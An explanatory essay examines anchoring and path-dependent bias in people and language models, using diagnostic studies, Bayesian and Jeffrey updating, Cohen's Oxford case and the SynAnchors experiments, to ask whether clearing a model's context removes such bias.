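# Path-dependent bias in language models and people, and what clearing the context does

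## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

A judgement is path-dependent if it depends on the route someone took to it, even when the total evidence is the same. Psychologists call this bias when the route makes the judgement worse, and they have described many cases in people. For example, an estimate can drift towards a number the person has just heard, or someone can keep a first answer despite evidence that should have changed their mind. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behave in some of the same ways. However, a user can restart a language model so that nothing from the earlier conversation reaches it, which nobody can do to a person. Some writers conclude that models, unlike people, can escape path-dependent bias.

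A patient with known epilepsy has collapsed. The heart tracing shows complete heart block, in which the electrical signal from the heart's upper chambers no longer reaches the lower ones. This alone can make a person collapse. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* uses the case to illustrate a typical model error, in which the model gives too much weight to the epilepsy and answers "seizure". A junior doctor could easily make the same mistake. If a colleague asks both to look again, the doctor rereads the notes knowing what she said the first time, perhaps in front of other people. The model's user can instead delete the exchange and give the notes to the same model without its first answer.

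Doctors call the human form of this bias premature closure. *CLIMB* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose patients with several conditions at once, defines it as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis, and notes that it was the most common cognitive factor in a 2005 study of diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Asking people to look again does not reliably help. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) gave 186 students four fictional cases. About a third of the students wrote down only their first impression. The rest wrote a first diagnosis, looked for details for and against it, proposed either two or six alternatives, and then gave a final answer. They kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they corrected an error 30 times and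 abandoned a right answer 40 times. Their lists included the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases, but they chose it as the final answer in only 41 or 42%.

Part of that last gap is trivial, since three guesses are more likely than one to include the correct diagnosis. A little under half of the first diagnoses were correct, so students were often right to keep them. The experimenters could not have the same students see the same case for the first time twice, so it is hard to say how much students stuck with their first diagnosis because they had already given it and how much because the cases were difficult.

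The crudest evidence on models has a similar gap. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) took 32 models through cases in three rounds, from the outpatient visit to the final characterisation of the disease. In 323 runs the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of those (65.6%) it was still not right by the third round. The paper's term for this is diagnostic anchoring. (Doctors use "anchoring" for any over-reliance on early information, while psychologists mostly use it for the influence of a number seen beforehand.) But a model can also stay wrong because the case is hard, and the percentage alone can't distinguish anchoring from difficulty.

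Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, use a better design. They split 1,035 cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one arm the models got the question at the start and could answer at any point, then revise. In the other they got it only with the last piece. Both arms presented the same evidence in the same order, so any difference in the final answers comes from getting the question, and usually answering it, too early. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini's final accuracy was 94.8% in the first arm and 95.0% in the second. For Med42-v2-70B, a model adapted for medicine, it was 68.3% and 79.0%. So some models stick with an early answer far more than others do. Across the study, models revised wrong answers to right ones at up to 10.6 times the rate at which they revised right answers to wrong ones. That is a much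 better ratio than the students had, but the models were receiving new evidence and the students were not.

### What a language model keeps between one answer and the next

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for applying them to text. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed during a conversation, regardless of its length or content.

The context is the part that changes. It consists of all the text the model receives when it produces its next words, including instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the model's own earlier output. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a context *c* and weights *θ*, it computes a probability for every possible next token, *P*(next token | *c*, *θ*). The software picks one, adds it to the end of *c*, and runs the model again on the longer text. Once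 the model has produced "seizure", that word stays in *c* for every token that follows. A first answer affects a second one because it goes back in as input, so no belief needs to persist anywhere in the machine.

A session is one continuous run in which the context accumulates. According to *Best practices*, Anthropic's user guide to its programming tool Claude Code, that context includes every message, every file the model reads and the output of every command. Nothing carries over from one session to the next unless software puts it back, which it often does. Claude Code, for example, loads a file of standing notes called CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, and it saves old conversations so that users can resume them.

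Clearing the context means starting again with none of the earlier conversation in the model's input. In most products, the new session still begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the maker places ahead of anything the user types. These prompts can be long. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

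### Bias and noise

Put the same question to a model in twenty fresh sessions and the answers will usually differ somewhat, because the software normally picks tokens partly at random. That scatter is noise. Bias is systematic error, the part that points the same way each time. For numerical estimates the two add up neatly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here bias is the distance between the average answer and the truth, and variance measures the scatter around that average. Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n* but doesn't change the bias. If the true value is 100 and twenty fresh sessions all give answers close to 120, their average is still off by about 20. Restarting a model many times and averaging its answers therefore reduces noise, but people can mistake the steadier result for a less biased one.

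Diagnoses can't be averaged, but we can check whether the errors favor a particular wrong answer. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients who arrived with a mistaken idea of their diagnosis. If the patient's idea only added confusion, about a third of the model's errors should have matched it by chance. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, and the models that lost the most accuracy also had the highest share of errors matching the patient's idea. These models are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models, but the method can still be used.

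A pattern like that is a fact about a model's answers, and *CLIMB* warns against inferring a model's internal state from such behaviour. The warning applies to every use of a psychological word like "anchoring" for a machine, because the word describes the machine's output and leaves open whether the cause resembles the human one.

### The argument in five steps

People who make the claim about restarting rarely state it precisely. The version below is a reconstruction from several writers' looser statements, and probably none of them would agree with all of it.

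1. Human path-dependent bias comes from retained memory of earlier thoughts and from attachment to them.
2. A model with fixed weights retains only its context.
3. A user can clear that context completely and cheaply.
4. So a cleared model is free of path-dependent bias.
5. So its reasoning is unbiased in this respect.

Step 1 is a psychological claim that could be false or incomplete. Steps 2 and 3 are engineering claims that are close to true by construction. If the new context is *c*₀, the model's output depends only on *c*₀ and *θ*, so a deleted conversation cannot influence it. People who reconsider a question cannot guarantee that their first look won't influence their second.

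But the guarantee holds only if the new context carries no trace of the old one, and traces get in easily. Anthropic advises users who have corrected the model more than twice on the same point to clear the context and write a better prompt using what they have learned. This is sensible advice, but the user keeps the beliefs she formed in the old conversation. If she has spent an hour believing that the fault lies in one file, her new prompt may well point to that file. Half-finished code on the disk and an automatic summary of the earlier conversation also carry the old approach forward.

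Even with a perfectly clean restart, step 4 claims more than steps 2 and 3 deliver. They establish that the model is free of the *erased* history. The patient with epilepsy shows the difference. Suppose the user deletes the answer "seizure" and pastes in the same notes. The notes still begin with the epilepsy. If the model went wrong because it gave too much weight to the first thing it read, it will read the same thing first again, and the restart will have removed the symptom and kept the cause. If it went wrong in the second look because its own first answer was sitting in the context, the restart removes exactly that. These are different faults, and "path-dependent bias" covers both. (Whether sensitivity to order is an error at all depends on whether the order itself carries information.)

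Step 5 is harmless as long as the words "in this respect" stay attached to it. They tend to fall off.

### Who makes the claim

The fullest popular version of the claim is Dmytro Nikolaiev's blog post *The Underrated Advantage of AI*. Nikolaiev sees the main advantage of machines as their lack of fatigue, but he adds that AI is never embarrassed and never emotionally attached to an approach. He gives the example of Alice, who works on a project full-time, and Bob, who drops in. Bob can be useful without being cleverer than Alice because he can see the project from outside. Nikolaiev argues that a copied model "doesn't have tunnel vision" and can take Bob's role as often as anyone likes.

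He is answering the objection that a thousand copies of one model are worth less than a thousand different models. He largely grants it, because copies are less diverse. But he replies that people credit a human team's success to its diversity, when part of the benefit came only from having somebody on the team who wasn't stuck, and copies can provide that part. In a footnote he adds that different models may not differ much anyway, because they were trained on roughly the same data. He gives no measurements, and a reader could accept everything he says about Alice and Bob without accepting step 4, since Bob has his own habits of thought.

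The idea is older than language models. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys what a mind running on a computer might do better than a human one. An upload (a human mind moved into software) might edit out its biases, while an artificial general intelligence "might never have the biases in the first place". Sotala also cites Shulman's 2010 suggestion of copying an upload while it is rested, then deleting it when it tires and starting again from the rested copy. This is very nearly what clearing the context does, but Shulman's purpose was to get rid of boredom and fatigue. Sotala's point about bias is separate and rests on how such a mind might be designed. Sotala had in mind systems that might bear little resemblance to the human psyche, whereas developers later trained language models on human writing.

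*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an imagined economy built on copying emulated brains. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. The Slate Star Codex review of the book gives the example of a surgeon copied after a good night's sleep. Whenever the current copy tires, the hospital replaces her with a fresh one. This example is again about fatigue, but Hanson also holds that minds grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, which is closer to path dependence. He also notes that spurs forgo the chance to learn from their tasks, a drawback that enthusiasts for restarting tend to leave out.

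The claim has become working advice among programmers. Anthropic recommends a fresh context for code review because "Claude won't be biased toward code it just wrote". This claim is limited to one bias with one source, and steps 2 and 3 support it fairly well, although it comes from a company advising on its own product. The same guide acknowledges that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, so the new context can introduce its own bias. *Fresh Eyes Pattern* goes directly from a review agent that starts with a clean slate to the broader claim that its analysis comes from "an unbiased perspective". *Get a second opinion from a fresh agent or a different model* more carefully argues that the context which produced a flaw will tend to approve it again because the premises are the same. Its title also offers the option of a different model, which would be pointless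 if clearing the context removed everything that mattered.

### The opposite view

Many psychologists would start from the view that a model's biases are mainly in its weights, which clearing the context does not change.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) makes the case in its strongest form. Years before chatbots reached the public, researchers found that word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them in large bodies of text, reproduced human implicit associations about race, gender and much else. Language models learned from the same kind of text. When asked directly, several widely used models described African Americans in positive terms. But when given the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, they were more likely to assign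 the African American English speaker to a low-status job, convict him and sentence him to death, a bias that did not come from anything in an earlier conversation.

They argue that cleaner training data would not be enough, because models do more than reproduce what is in it. They report that biases in model output are typically larger than those in the data or in the people who wrote it, and that some have no obvious human origin, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people. Further training to fit human preferences may make things worse by teaching a model to state the unbiased answer while the underlying association still influences its decisions. They extend the argument from social prejudice to reasoning, where models make the same errors as people on classic psychology tasks, often in exaggerated form. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*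 (2025) also traces cognitive biases to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

One item on their list is relevant to the advice to programmers. Models rate their own writing above that of other models even when human judges find the two equally good. If that holds for code, deleting the conversation would remove the model's reasoning and any memory of having written the code, but a fresh session of the same model would still favour the code because it is in the model's own style.

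The paper is a commentary that reports no new experiment, and its tone is campaigning. (Lehr declares a stake in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models.) Most of the work it cites concerns social categories, where what came first in a conversation hardly matters, so the paper does not show that a cleared model is still path-dependent. It comes close to refuting step 5 if that step is stated without its qualifier. It also gives a reason to doubt step 4. If models have learned from human writing to rely too heavily on whatever comes first, that tendency is in *θ* and will affect how they handle each new context.

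## When dependence on order or history is an error

To judge whether a model relies too heavily on whatever comes first, we need to know how much reliance would be right. Probability theory gives an exact answer for simple problems. The order should make no difference if it carries no information itself.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's collapse is as likely to have come from the heart as from a seizure. Call the heart explanation *H*. The odds of *H* are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so they start at 1:1. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that finding if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the doctor multiplies her odds by that ratio:

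odds after *E* = odds before *E* × *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not-*H*)

When she learns another finding *F*, she multiplies again, this time by *P*(*F* | *H*, *E*) / *P*(*F* | not-*H*, *E*), the ratio for *F* given that she already knows *E*. The product of the two ratios is *P*(*E* and *F* | *H*) / *P*(*E* and *F* | not-*H*). Since "*E* and *F*" means the same as "*F* and *E*", she would have got the same product by starting with *F*.

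Suppose one finding has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other ½, and knowing one finding doesn't change the ratio for the other. Starting from even odds, the final odds are 1 × 4 × ½ = 2, or 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. Multiplying by ½ first gives the same result.

Suppose a doctor gives the second finding she reads half the weight it deserves. Weight is easiest to measure in logarithms, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so halving a finding's weight means taking the square root of its ratio. If she reads the finding with ratio 4 first, her odds are 4 × √½, about 2.83, and she believes *H* at 74%. If she reads the other one first, her odds are ½ × √4 = 1, and she believes *H* at 50%. Both answers are wrong, because giving each finding its full weight yields odds of 4 × ½ = 2, or 67%.

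If she forgot the case and reread the notes in the same order, she would reach 74% again. Reading them in both orders and averaging the log-odds would cancel the effect of order, but she would end up at about 63% because she would still give the evidence too little weight overall. A colleague who halves the weight of everything reaches 59% in either order, which is further from the truth than her averaged estimate. A reasoner can therefore pass a test of order invariance and still be biased.

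### Evidence that comes in degrees

The rule above needs evidence that the reasoner is certain of, and people often have something vaguer. Someone hears a voice through a wall and becomes 80% sure that it is her brother's, but she couldn't say which features of the sound convinced her. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience moves the probability of *E* to *e*, the new probability of any other claim *A* is

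new *P*(*A*) = *e* × *P*(*A* | *E*) + (1 − *e*) × *P*(*A* | not-*E*)

where the conditional probabilities on the right keep their old values.

Jeffrey's rule can give different results when the same experiences come in a different order. If one experience moves the probability of *E* to 80% and another moves it to 40%, the later one sets the final probability. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, corrects a less obvious example of Jeffrey's, in which the two experiences bear on different questions. The numbers below are his, but the medical setting is added for illustration. A doctor wonders whether a patient has an infection and whether he has been taking his tablets. She gives a probability of 10% to infection with tablets, 20% to infection without them, 40% to tablets and no infection, and 30% to neither. One impression then moves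 the probability of infection to 50%, and another sets the probability that he has been taking his tablets to 50%.

| Route | Infection | Taking tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Before either impression | 30% | 50% |
| Infection set to 50%, then tablets set to 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Tablets set to 50%, then infection set to 50% | 50% | 45% |

Setting the probability for the tablets to 50% has a different effect on each route, even though the inputs look identical. On the last route it changes nothing, because the probability is already 50%. On the other route, the news about infection has already lowered it to 45%, so it takes some evidence to raise it back to 50%.

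According to Wagner, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s. A new probability reflects what the person already knew as well as what she has just learned, so two people who both arrive at 50% may have learned quite different things. In 1978 Hartry Field showed how to isolate what was just learned, using the ratio of new odds to old odds, which statisticians call a Bayes factor. On the first route, infection goes from odds of 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3, and the tablets go from 19:23 to 1:1, a factor of 23/19. If the doctor applies those same factors in the reverse order, the tablets first rise to 55%, and she finishes at 49% and 50%, as before. Whenever the Bayes factors are equal, the order doesn't matter. Jeffrey tried the simpler ratio of new to old probabilities, but in his own example this produced an intermediate step whose probabilities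 added up to slightly more than one.

Wagner therefore sees no paradox. He accepts that identical learning should lead to the same result in either order, but he calls it "profoundly mistaken" to measure identical learning by identical final probabilities.

Field had described his factor as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected that if every look at a dim object multiplies the odds by the same factor, someone could become almost certain of what it is just by looking repeatedly. Wagner answers that the mathematics works without Field's talk of stimuli. Multiplying by the same factor each time is a mistake in Garber's case because, under the odds form of Bayes' rule, a second look that merely repeats the first has a likelihood ratio of 1, given the first look, and should leave the odds unchanged.

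*Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (Lange, 2000) defends Jeffrey's rule differently. As summarised in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell, 2019), Lange holds that reversing the stated probabilities does not reverse the experiences behind them. In the tablets example, the experience that raises a probability from 45% to 50% can't be the same as one that leaves it at 50%. The apparent failures therefore don't involve the same experiences in a different order. Cassell replies that the rule is defective either way, because either its result depends on the order of its inputs or, on Lange's defence, it takes the wrong kind of input, unlike ordinary Bayesian updating.

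This dispute is about how to describe evidence, and none of them argues that the same information should support different conclusions in different orders. With text, it is usually easy to tell whether the information is the same, since one can give a model the same sentences in a different order. It is harder to tell when a user writes "I'm now 80% sure it's the database". Her 80% already takes into account everything she has told the model, so a model that treats the figure as new evidence counts that information twice.

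Other people's opinions raise the same problem. Suppose someone at 40% meets two equally well-informed people, one at 80% and the other at 20%, and each time moves halfway towards the other person's view. Meeting the 80% person first takes her to 60% and then to 40%. Meeting the 20% person first takes her to 30% and then to 55%. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, makes this kind of result an objection to the view that people should compromise with their peers, at least as philosophers usually understand compromise. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, ask how to merge one's own 40% with a newspaper columnist's 80% so that the order of reading columns doesn't matter. Given some neutral assumptions, they find that only multiplying the odds will do it. That gives 73% where splitting the difference gives 60%. (It also treats the columnist's opinion as new information. If both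 people formed their views from the same report, multiplying counts the report twice.)

### When dependence does no harm

The order of information is often evidence. A referral letter usually opens with what its writer thought most important, so a reader who gives the opening extra weight is using that information. In Bayes' rule, she multiplies by one more likelihood ratio, for the writer's choice of order. But if the letter opens with the patient's epilepsy only because the hospital's form asks for medical history first, that ratio is 1 and the extra weight is a mistake. A reader often can't tell whether the writer or a form determined the order.

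A number in a question can also be a reasonable hint. If someone asks whether a bridge is longer or shorter than 900 metres, the bridge is probably not 40 metres long, because people seldom ask about lengths far from the true one. Someone who doesn't know the bridge is therefore right to move her estimate towards 900, but she would be wrong to do so if she had watched a random device produce the number, as the subjects of some anchoring experiments do.

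Limited time can also excuse dependence on order. Suppose a doctor acts as soon as she is 90% sure, and the notes contain three findings with likelihood ratios of 3, 3 and ¼. Starting from even odds, she reaches 9:1, or 90%, after the first two and stops. Had she read the ¼ first, she would have gone through all three and finished at 69%. Her judgement depends on the order of the notes, but 90% is the right probability given what she has read. Whether she should have read on depends on how much time it takes and how bad a mistake would be. This excuse is weaker for a language model reading a page of notes, because the model processes all of the text before it produces the first word of an answer.

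Early beliefs also affect what further evidence people get. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, considers two people who disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder. Such people tend to disagree more after seeing the same mixed evidence. If one of them looks harder for flaws in the studies that go against her view, and finds real ones, she has evidence that the other person lacks. Kelly concludes that, if justification depends only on the evidence a person has, her uneven scrutiny doesn't undermine her belief. That seems right, but she still seems at fault for the uneven scrutiny, since she might have found just as many flaws in the studies she liked.

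Some experimenters argue that intuitions about philosophical thought experiments are unreliable because they change with the order in which people read the cases. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) replies that the principle behind this argument is ambiguous. On one reading, there is good evidence that intuitions are sensitive to order, but it is false that this sensitivity makes them unreliable. On the other, there is little evidence that intuitions are sensitive to order, and the principle would also count against deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, since order affects all of them in that sense. Someone who changes her mind about one case because an earlier case taught her something has made no obvious mistake.

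### Cohen at Oxford

Some influences on belief have nothing to do with the order of the evidence. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction if they had studied at Oxford and reject it if they had studied at Harvard. The distinction separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", from sentences whose truth also depends on how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

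*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as something that influenced the belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Nearly every belief has such influences, so if they all made belief irrational, people would have to give up almost all their beliefs. Ronald Dworkin took the opposite view, that someone with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that her upbringing led her to it, which Vavova finds absurd. A woman who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnotist's activities are not evidence about Maine.

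In her test case, you take part in an experiment, watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and find the data convincing. The experimenters then write to tell you that, for half of the participants, the video contained subliminal cues that led them to read the data as supporting a particular conclusion. They won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been lucky, because you would be relying on the very opinion that is in doubt.

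Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments that led to it. A stricter principle would require people to revise unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. This leads quickly to scepticism, because nobody has independent proof that their mind works properly in general. In the pet-therapy case, error is only a bare possibility until the recipient learns from the experimenters' letter that there is a 50% chance of having been in the primed group.

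On this principle, Cohen should probably lose confidence. He thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers, so he has no reason, apart from his own view of the distinction, to think the mistake was made at Harvard. He could keep his belief if he had a separate reason to trust Oxford more on this point. For example, Vavova imagines that Quine, Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction, was enormously charismatic and that Ayer, his Oxford counterpart, was a bore. Harvard students would then be more likely to have adopted their teacher's opinion whatever its merits.

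One attempt to explain away the problem appeals to permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational opinion. If that view is right, Cohen and his Harvard counterpart may both be rational. Vavova answers that a person can still violate her own standards, and an irrelevant influence may be a sign that she has. A model that, under the same instructions, gives opposite answers when the same evidence is reordered looks more like someone violating her own standards than like two reasonable people disagreeing.

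The other attempt comes from Roger White, who thinks Cohen is really worried about disagreement. Vavova replies that there can be reason to worry even when everyone agrees. If a dictator has brainwashed everybody, the lack of dissent is no comfort. Agreement among a thousand copies of one model isn't much comfort either.

Starting afresh might not help Cohen. If he could erase his years at Oxford and go to Harvard, he would probably come out rejecting the distinction, with just as much reason to worry. If he erased his whole philosophical education, he would escape both influences but be unable to judge the question. Vavova considers a more extreme Cohen, whose every other belief rests on the distinction. If he sets it aside to check it, he has no independent beliefs left to check it against. She thinks her principle doesn't apply to him, since it applies only where some independent ground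 remains. Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, is less confident that philosophers can draw such a line. She suggests that any justification for a principle requiring people to abandon belief in cases of this general kind would also support scepticism about everything.

A fresh start would do more for the subject of the pet-therapy experiment. If she could return to the moment before the video and read the data without it, she would know that her new opinion owed nothing to the cues. Clearing a model's context does the same for an influence in the conversation, but if the influence is in the weights, every fresh session is another Oxford graduate. And a changed answer is worth trusting only if there is reason to think the fresh session is better placed. The pet-therapy subject has such a reason, because the cues could only mislead her, whereas a deleted conversation may have contained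 something useful. (The cheapest check is to ask the model, in the same session, whether its earlier answer has biased it. This fails Vavova's requirement of independence, because the reply comes from the context that is under suspicion.)

### How to test for it

With a model, a user can run an experiment that Cohen could only imagine. She gives the model the same evidence each time and changes one thing, such as the order of the findings, or whether an irrelevant number or an earlier answer appears before the question. She starts a new session for every run so that the runs can't affect each other. She should also randomize the order and say so in the prompt, because otherwise the model may be right to treat the order as a hint.

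Then she has to compare the difference between the two versions with the scatter among repeated runs of the same version. Suppose the model answers "heart" in 8 of 10 sessions with one order and in 6 of 10 with the other. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the standard error of a difference between two proportions is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

which here is also 20 points, so chance could easily have produced the gap. If the counts were 40 and 30 out of 50, the gap would be the same size but the standard error would be about 9 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. Setting the software to pick the most probable token every time removes most of the scatter without solving the problem. A single changed answer might then come from any trivial change in the text, so the tester needs to see how often harmless rewording changes the answer too.

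Averages over many cases can hide an order effect. If putting one finding first raises the model's confidence by 20 points in half the cases and lowers it by 20 points in the other half, the average change is zero, although every answer depends on the order. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing the model's answers to the two versions case by case. Psychologists can't show one person the same case afresh, so they usually assign people at random to one version or the other and compare the groups, which reveals an average effect but gives little information about any particular person.

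If the order carries no information and the answers differ between orders by more than random variation, at least one set of answers is biased, even if nobody knows the correct answer. To find out which, the tester needs cases with known answers and a neutral version to compare against, such as the same question without an irrelevant number. If an earlier exchange makes the model's answers more accurate, the tester should leave it in.

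## Anchoring in people and in language models

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, numbered from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked each subject whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, and paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, so it should not have affected anyone's estimate.

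The same paper describes anchoring without an outside number. Students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8, written as a multiplication in either ascending or descending order. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the students had multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. Both groups had the same information, so this is path dependence in the strict sense.

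Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a way to compare such effects across questions. They asked one group for estimates without any anchor, and used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those guesses as the low and high anchors for other people. The anchoring index is

(median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

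Suppose one group hears 500 and another hears 2,500 before estimating how many people work at a hospital, and their medians are 900 and 1,700. The medians differ by 800 and the anchors by 2,000, so the index is 800 / 2,000 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The wheel experiment gives 20 / 55, or 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of 0.49 over 15 questions.

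The index depends on where the experimenter sets the anchors. If the high anchor for the hospital were 10,000 and the median after it rose only to 2,000, the estimates would have moved further but the index would drop to 1,100 / 9,500, or 0.12. Two studies can therefore both find an index of 0.4 even if their subjects are not equally suggestible.

### Two explanations of the human effect

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. They proposed that people start at the anchor, see that it is wrong, and move in the right direction but stop too soon. On a common version of this account, people stop at the first value that seems plausible, so their estimate falls at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. If so, people who try harder should end up further from the anchor, and a warning or a reward should reduce the bias.

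Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed selective accessibility instead. To decide whether a river is longer or shorter than 3,000 kilometres, someone considers whether it might be about that long and recalls facts that fit, such as how many countries it crosses. Those facts are still fresh in her mind when she makes her own estimate. On this account the comparison causes the bias, so trying harder at the estimate won't help much, and a number that nobody compares with anything should have little effect. The anchor should also have less effect when the comparison and the estimate concern different things. Strack and Mussweiler found a much smaller effect when people compared a monument's height with the anchor but estimated its width.

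Incentives and warnings don't reliably reduce anchoring, which also favours the selective accessibility explanation. A study of car experts by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) supports it too. The researchers suggested a price for a used car and found that this price influenced the experts less if they were also asked for reasons against it. That question makes people recall facts that don't fit the anchor.

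Other results fit the theory badly. Wong and Kwong (2000) found that 7,300 metres and 7.3 kilometres have different effects as anchors, although they are the same length and should bring the same facts to mind. Strack and Mussweiler themselves found that people first asked about the age of 140 gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age at death than people first asked about the age of 9, though it is hard to see what facts could fit the idea that he lived to 140. Epley and Gilovich showed that people do adjust when they supply the starting point themselves. For example, Americans asked when George Washington became president tend to start from 1776 and move forward. Both processes probably occur, with different kinds of anchor.

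Large replications have confirmed the basic anchoring effect when the number is part of the question. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. All four produced strong effects, larger than those in the original study. The numbers were clearly too high or too low, but they were about the thing participants had to estimate.

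The evidence that unrelated numbers anchor people's estimates is much weaker. Wilson and colleagues reported in 1996 that paying attention to a number could shift a later estimate, even if people weren't first asked to compare the number with the quantity they were estimating. Brewer and Chapman had trouble reproducing this reliably in *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect* (2002). Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, and then what price they would accept. In a large sample, the random price had no detectable effect on their answers to the second question. Like the wheel experiment, this procedure included a comparison, so the wheel result may overstate how much an obviously random number usually matters.

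### The SynAnchors experiments

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ran both kinds of test on 11 language models. They built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions, by having a language model draft candidates and people select from them and look up the answers.

Sixty of the questions follow the two-step procedure. For example, the model first says, in one word, whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500. It then estimates the number in answer to a second question that doesn't mention 2,500, while the first exchange stays in its context. Huang and colleagues ran each question 100 times with a low anchor and 100 with a high one. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain (*p* < 0.05) and the index was above 0.4.

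The other 40 questions each follow a sentence containing an irrelevant number. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" precedes a question about the weight of a pelican, but the question doesn't ask for a comparison with that number. The experimenters collected 100 answers to each question with the sentence and 100 without it. They counted a question as anchored if the answers differed by more than 20% on average and the difference was statistically significant.

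The table gives results for six of the models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer. The two-step results for Qwen3 come from 30 runs per question instead of 100.

| Model | Average index, two-step | Anchored, two-step | Anchored, irrelevant number | Anchored, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
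| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

All 11 models showed some anchoring, and the two reasoning models showed the least. The gap between small and large models was much wider for irrelevant numbers than for two-step questions. An irrelevant number from a slot machine changed Llama-3.2-1B's answers on two thirds of the questions and Qwen3's on one in twenty, while the rates for two-step questions ranged only from about a third to a little under two thirds. So the strongest of these models look more like people, who are strongly influenced by a number in the question but often not by an irrelevant one.

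The top of the range, 61%, is unreliable. Huang and colleagues dropped any question on which a model gave too few usable answers, and the smallest model often failed to follow the instructions. That model's three percentages are consistent only if two of the 60 two-step questions were kept (one anchored out of two, plus 22 out of 36, makes 23 out of 38, or 60.5%). Its index of 0.50 would then be an average of two numbers.

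### Whether models anchor as much as people

Huang and colleagues cite a human range of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for the index and conclude that most of the models are at least as anchored as people. This is true of six of the 11 models in their data. The other five, including GPT-4o and both reasoning models, fall below the human range.

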